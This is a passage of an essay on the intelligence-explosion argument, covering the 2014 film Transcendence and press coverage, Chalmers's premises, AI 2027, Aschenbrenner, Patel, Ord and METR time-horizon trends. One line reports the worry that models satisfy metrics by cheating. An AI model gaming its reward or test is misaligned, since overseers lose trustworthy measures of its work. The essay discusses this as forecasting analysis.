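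Baum wasn't sure that Caster should have been stopped. If the internet and other electronics never came back, he argued, civilisation could not expand beyond Earth, and that loss would far outweigh the danger from Caster, who had mostly done good. If the damage was temporary, destroying Caster would give people time to think, and they would vividly remember what had happened when they next made a decision about AI.

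### What else happened in 2014 and 2015

*Transcendence* came out in the middle of a crowded period. Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's success starts a boom in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers |
| October 2013 | James Barrat publishes *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence |
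| 26 January 2014 | Google announces that it has bought the AI company DeepMind and sets up an AI ethics board |
| 18 April 2014 | *Transcendence* opens in the United States |
| April and May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their articles |
| July to September 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| October 2014 | Elon Musk calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" |
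| 2 December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race |
| 16 December 2014 | *Ex Machina*, another film about AI, comes out |
| January 2015 | AI researchers and others meet in Puerto Rico; Hawking, Musk and Russell sign an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial; Bill Gates says he is concerned |

The film cannot have caused Russell's concern. He had spoken about the subject at a conference in 2013, and GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) describes him as a member of the Cambridge centre's advisory board seven weeks before the film opened. The film does explain why the four scientists published when they did, and it gave reporters an easy way to present the story. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said the film had certainly got Hawking thinking, which was a guess but shows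 how the press linked the film to his warning.

The later warnings have other explanations. Bostrom's book made the case at length and much more carefully than a film could. Brundage (2015), reviewing it, wrote that earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. When Musk tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", he was recommending Bostrom's book, although he had also appeared briefly in *Transcendence*, in the audience at Caster's speech. Scientific American traced the warnings by Gates, Hawking and Musk to Tegmark's work at the Future of Life Institute.

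Hawking's BBC interview seems to have had an effect of its own. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* credited him with having "revived the debate", which suggests that the interest of the spring had faded. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, places the warnings by famous people after the technical revival of AI that began around 2010, and doubts how much many of them knew about AI. On this account, the successes of machine learning came first, and the film would have been one of several convenient occasions for celebrities to draw attention to the dangers. Timelines Wiki credits *Ex Machina* with increasing public discussion of AI safety, but its entries for 2014 do not mention *Transcendence*.

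### Do measures of public interest show an effect?

Fast and Horvitz (2016) made the longest count, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched thirty years of the New York Times, more than three million articles, for paragraphs about AI, and paid three people to read each of the roughly 8,000 they found. The share of articles that discussed AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, more than four years before the film. Fast and Horvitz said the cause was unclear, but noted that the rise followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers.

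They also measured the fear that people will lose control of AI, which is closer to the film's subject. As a share of AI articles, it more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. A similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015 suggests that the trend was not limited to one newspaper. But the readers found only 231 mentions of the fear in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year, and Fast and Horvitz counted them by calendar year. Their total for 2014 therefore does not separate the film's effect from the effects of the purchase of DeepMind, Bostrom's book, and Musk's and Hawking's statements.

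A later press count suggests that the topic got much less attention in 2014 than in later years. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 since 2005, but the number rose noticeably only from about 2017, and she thought advances in machine learning were a likely reason. Her search would have missed articles that discussed the singularity or a robot takeover without using that phrase, as many film reviews must have done. But it does cover warnings like the one Hawking and his co-authors published, and there was no lasting surge of those in 2014.

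Search data add little. Popular Science's *We Know What You've Been Googling* reported the searches that had grown most on Google in 2014. The top ten included the film *Frozen* but nothing about AI or the singularity. This rules out a craze for the idea, but not a smaller rise in interest. Opinion polls can't settle the question either, since Fast and Horvitz noted that polls about AI were recent and that nobody had repeated them over time.

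Weekly search figures from several countries would be a better test, because the film opened in Britain a week later than in the United States. If searches for "singularity" also rose a week later in Britain, the film would be a likely cause. Even then, its effect would be hard to separate from that of the scientists' articles, which reached American readers on the film's first weekend and British readers six days after it opened there.

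Machine learning researchers were less impressed than the newspapers. In a 2026 memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI safety researcher recalls that colleagues dismissed Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI, from before machine learning took over. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, all played down the danger at first, and Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared it to overpopulation on Mars. So the people who warned the public in 2014 mostly hadn't developed the methods behind the recent progress. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the risk himself.

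## How does the argument run when machine learning drives it?

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) asked which ways of building human-level AI would also lead beyond human level, and machine learning was one of his answers. An uploaded mind, like the hero of the 2014 film *Transcendence*, is a poor starting point for an intelligence explosion because, as Chalmers pointed out, a perfect copy of a brain is exactly as intelligent as the original, and copying it more accurately will not make it more intelligent.

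### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers set out Good's argument with three labels. *AI* means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* one more intelligent than any human, and *AI++* a superintelligence by his demanding standard, far beyond any human. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

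If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. A worldwide ban could therefore prevent superintelligence without refuting his argument.

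One of his reasons for the first premise was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He did not rely on the hardware trends that Vinge and Kurzweil had used. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

The second premise needs what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning qualifies because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process. Since 2010, laboratories have done both many times, through better methods and more compute, so this part of his argument now has far more evidence behind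 it. Chalmers saw little reason to expect the method to stop working at exactly the human level, though an opponent could still argue that it will stop at about that point.

The third premise depends on the assumption missing from Good's version, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers named this the *proportionality thesis*. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first maker. Chalmers thought the thesis was the most promising target for opponents, who could argue, for instance, that the gains shrink from one generation to the next.

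Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. This version needs an ability, G, such that whoever has more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it again. Programming might be such an ability. The argument also needs a second ability, H, that people care about, such as doing science, and that rises when G rises enough. If G grows explosively, H does too, but only as far as the two remain correlated. Chalmers found this more believable for science than for happiness. He added that a machine far below human level at most things could in principle start the process if it was good at making better machines, though he was not sure that such machines would exist.

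He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still expect nothing dramatic for two hundred years. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

### The four steps

People who argue from machine learning today have two things that Chalmers lacked, a particular method that works and figures for how fast it is improving. Their argument runs as follows:

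1. Machine learning keeps improving fast.
2. AI takes over AI research.
3. The feedback between better AI and faster research sustains itself.
4. The gains spread beyond AI research and transform the world.

Therefore a technological singularity will come soon.

Step 3 is the proportionality thesis, with skill at AI research in place of G. Step 4 is the claim that the abilities people care about rise with that skill.

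All four steps are empirical, but some are harder to test than others. Researchers can measure how fast models are improving and how much of a laboratory's work AI does. Nobody can yet observe what happens after AI has taken over the research, so the evidence on step 3 is indirect and comes mostly from estimates of how quickly new discoveries get harder to make. Step 4 depends on whether a system that excels at AI research will also excel at other intellectual work, and on factories, laws and customers.

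A slowdown in machine learning before AI can do AI research would undermine the claim that a singularity is coming soon, but little else in the argument. Slower progress or a new method could still produce such AI within the centuries Chalmers allows. A slowdown after that point would matter less, because AI systems could look for the next method themselves.

If AI takes over most of the research but not all of it, people become the bottleneck. If they still have to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quick the machines are at the rest. If AI takes over everything but the feedback weakens, research speeds up sharply once, then slows as the discoveries get harder. AI might still overtake human experts in every field, but more slowly, giving people more time to react. If only the fourth step fails, laboratories have extraordinary AI researchers,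 but life outside the laboratories goes on much as before.

The conclusion needs all four steps, so modest disagreements about each can add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step an 84 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 50 per cent. At 67 per cent a step, the conclusion's chance falls to about 20 per cent. Two AI forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, differed by about this much when they debated whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil put it at around 20 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They did not get their numbers by multiplying steps, and they agreed on much more than their host had expected.

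### Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, built his case on the first step. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and algorithmic efficiency by about the same, which together made a factor of about ten a year. He added gains from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks.

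Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that models had gone from roughly the level of a preschool child to that of a clever secondary school pupil in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, and called human-level AI by then "strikingly plausible". People can measure the growth in compute and efficiency. But the argument also relies on the comparison with schoolchildren, which is an impression, to get from ten thousand times more effective compute to a machine that can do AI research.

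Aschenbrenner then argued, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, laboratories would need to automate only AI research, not every job. A decade of progress at his rate is a factor of 100,000. At the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it would still be a factor of about 10,000. But researchers made the earlier discoveries while their compute for experiments was growing every year, and AI systems making a decade of progress in one year would have to do so without most of that growth.

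### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) relies mostly on the second and third steps. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain deliberately trains its models to be good at AI research. The forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the feedback becomes the main driver of progress, and the authors said their uncertainty grew substantially from then on, since events might go up to about five times slower or faster.

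They measured the feedback with a *progress multiplier*, the speed of algorithmic progress relative to what people could manage without AI. It accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. The last figure in the table comes from Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
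| Early 2026 | help human researchers, mostly with code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | nearly match the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | outdo every human programmer | 4 |
| End of the scenario | do all AI research at a superhuman level | 2,500 |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. This raises the multiplier only from 3 to 4, because writing code was just one of the things holding research back. The models lack *research taste*, the ability to choose what to study and which experiments to run. In January, the model's taste was only as good as that of a scientist at the 25th percentile within OpenBrain. Taste is hard to train because the results of a choice take a long time to arrive and there are few examples to learn from. OpenBrain trains it by giving teams of a thousand copies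 open-ended research problems and scoring the results. In an interview with Lawfare, the authors put the full automation of AI research in the middle of 2027.

The scenario also describes how a model could train a better one. First, a laboratory uses a lot of compute on each answer, by letting the model think for a long time or running many copies, and keeps only the best answers. Then it trains a new model to reach those answers quickly. The new model starts from a higher level, so the laboratory can repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go this way. The method depends on telling good answers from bad ones, which is easy in Go, mathematics and much of programming. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 models can also judge work whose quality is more subjective.

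A high multiplier does not show how far progress can go. In the authors' example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year until AI makes research a hundred times faster, and then it halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after another five to ten years, the AI researchers run out after 18 to 37 days. The cost falls by a factor of 32 to about 1,000 in that time, and then stops falling.

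Sceptics had objected that a shortage of compute would hold up progress. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that about half of AI progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms. If compute stayed fixed and algorithms improved ten times as fast, he argued, AI would still improve five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold speed-up, and researchers need compute to find out which algorithms are better. Alexander also suggested, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, reading the scenario as roughly an 80th percentile case for speed, meaning that progress would probably be slower.

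### Altman's gentle version

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the least alarming version of the argument in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that progress would obviously be very different if AI let people do a decade's research in a year or a month, but he did not argue that AI would speed up research that much.

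Most of his essay concerns the fourth step, and it includes two feedback loops that do not need AI to do research. In the first, AI earns money, which pays for more data centres, which run more AI. In the second, people build a million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots could then mine, drive and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. The cost of intelligence would eventually fall towards the cost of electricity. So the world might change enormously even if the second or third step failed. But these loops depend on mines, power stations and construction, so they would probably run much more slowly than a software loop.

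Altman expected people to find the change "impressive but manageable", because the singularity "happens bit by bit". He pictured progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks steep ahead and flat behind. But an exponential looks like that from every point, so this is no reason to think that a takeoff has begun now rather than in 1950. If people can manage the change throughout, it also isn't a singularity in most of the other writers' sense. Fortune (2026) contrasted Altman's picture with an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress. The magazine attributed that idea to Kurzweil, though it is closer to Vinge's.

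### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The most discussed recent argument for the second step is *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 13 November 2026. Patel (2026) wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. He took it as established, partly by METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was already speeding up AI research, and what had happened in mathematics persuaded him that it would soon do much more.

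In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel's explanation was that current AI is extremely good at problems that are *well-scoped*, meaning someone has stated exactly what would count as a solution, and *checkable*, meaning there is a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeds. A laboratory can automatically reward a model for solving such problems, and the model can keep trying until something works.

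He then argued that AI research consists largely of problems like this, and that solving them is worth more there than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they care about a puzzle such as how many pairs of dots can lie exactly one unit apart mainly because the answer may lead to new ideas. AI laboratories want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and if it does, they can use it without knowing why. Patel added that the past fifteen years of deep learning had needed little new theory. Trying one idea after another, which would be a dull way to do mathematics, could therefore be enormously valuable in machine learning.

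His main example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that its central component, attention, was a good way to pass information along a text and to spread training over many chips. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, AI may be able to make other overdue discoveries, because it has plenty of patience and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. But it is much easier to see afterwards which parts belonged together. A whole field of capable people took two years to combine them, which suggests that choosing the right combination was a large part of the work.

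### Ord's objection

In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord had already questioned how much of mathematics AI was taking over. He pointed out that machines had automated numerical calculation in the twentieth century, and algebraic manipulation over the past forty years, without putting mathematicians out of work. He argued that proof is next, but that asking the right questions and opening new fields are harder than proof.

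Ord argued that a good mathematician must find the important questions while skipping nearly all the unimportant ones, because there are too many to check. More mathematical statements would fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could settle any of them in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Ord also measured how much a question contributes. If a theorem takes 200 bits of information to state, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the proof supplies the last one. This measures how narrowly the question specifies the theorem, which is not quite the same as how hard the question was to think of.

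New fields change which questions people can ask. Nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory. Ord thought somebody could have explained the basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody had those ideas for two thousand years. He saw very little evidence that AI could invent new fields. There is no good test of whether a question is worth asking, so there is no automatic reward for training a model to ask better ones. But he also saw little evidence that AI couldn't invent new fields, and he thought it might acquire the skills very quickly.

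Ord was writing about the future of mathematicians, not an intelligence explosion, but he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't start one. Patel quoted the essay in November but emphasized that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. If AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, their absence will slow it less.

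The reply is good but limited, because it shows how much AI can do once people have chosen the question, as mathematicians had for the Millennium problems. AI research also has a standing question, which is what change will make the next model better. But the possible changes, like the possible mathematical statements, are too numerous to explore in full, so somebody has to decide which to try. Ord himself likened good questions in mathematics to good hypotheses in science. Choosing them takes research taste, which *AI 2027* treats as the last human advantage.

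Taste matters more when testing a bad idea uses more compute. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but to check an idea about training, a laboratory has to train a model, and an improvement that works in a small model may disappear in a large one. If most ideas can be tested with small experiments, AI can make up for poor taste with a huge number of attempts. If the important ones need large experiments, compute limits the number of attempts, and a person or machine that chooses well has a great advantage.

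### From better research to better everything

Other critics asked whether "better AI" can be measured. Cindy Wu objected on X that researchers must define a metric before a machine can improve on it, and that defining metrics a model cannot satisfy by cheating is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026) proposed several metrics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. The simplest is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others are how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argued that good learning methods carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both turned out to work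 far more widely.

This answers Wu better for early training, where predicting text is the whole task, than for the work people eventually want AI to do. Patel conceded that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, including video editing. He therefore expects a narrow AI researcher to produce a generally capable successor.

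This jump runs from what forecasters call a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can take over AI research, to a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is roughly a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the first to lead quickly to the second, because it can build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that people who expect superintelligence much later usually dispute this link. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which a laboratory cannot produce just by working faster. He pointed out that measurements of a laboratory's speed are no evidence against their view. Tadepalli found the view plausible but had not studied it enough to take a side.

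Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine learning researchers can do without knowing any other subject, so an AI doing such research could presumably do it too. However, the result covers only the stage in which models learn from text, and much of what a video editor or a surgeon knows was never written down. Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks.

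## Is machine learning improving fast enough, and will it go on?

If AI models keep improving at their present pace, by late 2027 the best of them could complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, at least where a computer can check the result. That would be fast enough for the first step of the argument. But some possible causes of this pace cannot last, and models are weaker at work that a computer cannot check.

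### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times people on a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The people are professionals with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

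p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and k sets how quickly p falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and success varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires also come to each task without any background, as a new contractor would. Someone who knew the project well might finish a "two-hour"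 task much sooner.

### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The best model tested had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

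The horizon grew from one hour to 27 in twenty months, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At the old rate, it would have reached only about seven hours. This comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

The pace seems to have picked up around 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. So progress is much faster than the long-run trend, but these figures don't show it still speeding up during 2026. The gap between 89 and 110 days could easily come from the change of tasks. In terms of the equation at the start, this looks like a switch from one exponential to a steeper one, which is enough for the first step.

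The horizon estimated for any one model is much less certain than the trend. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

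*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This is because overestimating the length of every task by the same factor makes every horizon too long by that factor but doesn't change the time between doublings. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

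One forecast based on the trend has done well so far. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

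### How far away is a working month?

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The number of doublings from 27 hours to each is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so reaching a month takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings. The dates below are counted from November 2026.

| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
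| One working month | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One working year | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

Even at the old rate, models would reach a working year within four years. The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The doubling time stays constant. If it lengthens as tasks get longer, every date moves back.
- The starting figure is right. An error of a factor of 2.3 moves each date by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the new rate and eight at the old.
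- Success half the time is enough. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent success but only one hour at 80 per cent. If that ratio still holds, models will need about 23 months, not nine, to do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability.
- A month-long task is like a day-long task, only longer. Most month-long work depends on colleagues and on knowledge of what went before, so METR may struggle even to find self-contained examples.

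According to Todd, many people think the last assumption is too cautious. They argue that a model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. One of Todd's readers, who had once agreed, replied that human careers don't work this way, since getting good at projects lasting a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer able to direct the development of a million lines of code. The reply is persuasive about people, but a laboratory can train a model on far more long projects than anyone completes in a career, if it can find or make enough of them.

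### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks come mostly from software, so faster progress on them might only show that laboratories have concentrated on programming. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is broader. It combines many benchmarks (37 when Todd wrote in spring 2026) into one score for each model. A statistical method estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

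This index also shows faster progress from early 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. That gain equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

Because the two measures agree, METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to have produced the whole acceleration. But a point on Epoch AI's index has no meaning outside it. Models that gain a steady 14 points a year on the index have time horizons that grow exponentially. The index is therefore better for spotting a change of pace than for judging how close a model is to doing AI research.

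### Mathematics in 2026

The year's most dramatic results were in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

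Open problems have no such ceiling, and their solutions cannot have been in the training data. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July Claude Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Claude and Levent Alpöge.

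*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Even so, AI fails at most of the open problems it tries. OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt, and in October published solutions or progress on 372.

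In September, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that expert scrutiny had shown the summer's mathematical breakthroughs to be less novel than they appeared. That could be true of many individual papers, but it is hard to maintain about the year as a whole, since the Riemann hypothesis was settled two months later.

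The Riemann proof also shows that mathematicians can have a computer check their work, which is possible in few other fields. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No person could have read it, but nobody needed to read it to know that it was correct. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

### Could the curve flatten?

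Theodore Modis objected to Kurzweil that the start of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and the same objection applies to time horizons. METR replies that an S-curve fits its data badly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when an S-curve is fitted to the early part alone. But this also means that the data cannot rule out that growth will soon level off.

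*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, makes the more specific prediction that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, with a full return to seven-month doublings. It attributes part of the recent pace to *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training, which rewards success at tasks. While this stage uses 1 per cent of a laboratory's training compute, the laboratory can make it ten times larger by adding only 9 per cent to the total. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase multiplies total compute by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

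METR's November figures don't show that slowdown, and the record on the Epoch index also came after the essay. The forecast period has another year left. If the forecast proves right, models will reach month-long and year-long tasks earlier because of the years of fast growth, and the last column of the table will apply.

Progress in the earlier stage, text prediction, has meanwhile sped up at OpenAI. In November the company published figures for its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These broke from their earlier trend, while combined measures of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model might predict text much better without doing correspondingly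 better on long tasks. If they are right, better text prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the trend in time horizons will continue.

### Can the inputs keep growing?

Laboratories have kept up the pace partly by using several times more compute every year. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and time horizons both used to grow about three- to fourfold a year. If that relation holds, lengthening the horizon 74-fold, to one working year, would take about 74 times the compute. Compute growing 3.5-fold a year would reach that level in 41 months, almost the same as the table's figure for the old doubling time.

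Such growth in compute gets expensive. If the price of compute falls by 30 per cent a year, as Todd says it has historically, a laboratory that wants 3.5 times as much compute each year must spend about 2.5 times as much money each year. Over four years its spending would grow 36-fold, or 150-fold if prices stayed flat. In the four months before Todd wrote, prices had risen by 30 per cent, a sign that demand was growing faster than the supply of chips.

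*METR Time Horizons* puts the limit on scaling at around 2030, after which continuing at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars. This is a rough judgement about what companies could pay. At the new doubling rate, time horizons would reach a working year in 2028, before that estimated limit, but at the old rate they would get there only in mid-2030, when companies may be running out of money for further scaling.

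Since 2024, though, time horizons have grown about tenfold a year without compute growing any faster than before. Either better methods must have contributed more to progress, or laboratories must have directed their compute more effectively at the kind of task METR uses. Both trends could continue for a while without more money.

One-off increases can also look like a change of trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, seemed to be ahead of schedule at programming. It cost about five times as much to use as the company's earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A laboratory can get next year's model early by making one unusually large jump in size, but it cannot repeat the jump every few months. Todd thought that such a jump or chance was the most likely explanation, and doubted that AI was yet speeding up research enough to explain the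 result. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, and that AI's own contribution is probably the main reason, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best on the checkable problems that Patel described, and is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction. If most recent progress came from automatic checking, a trend on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at the rest of AI research.

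To measure the difference, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a real research task with no answer key, and had its own researchers judge the results. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

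But models are also improving at work that software cannot check. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it had rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This need not contradict the harsher verdict, since a researcher can find a design passable and still have no use for it. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from a move between two grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

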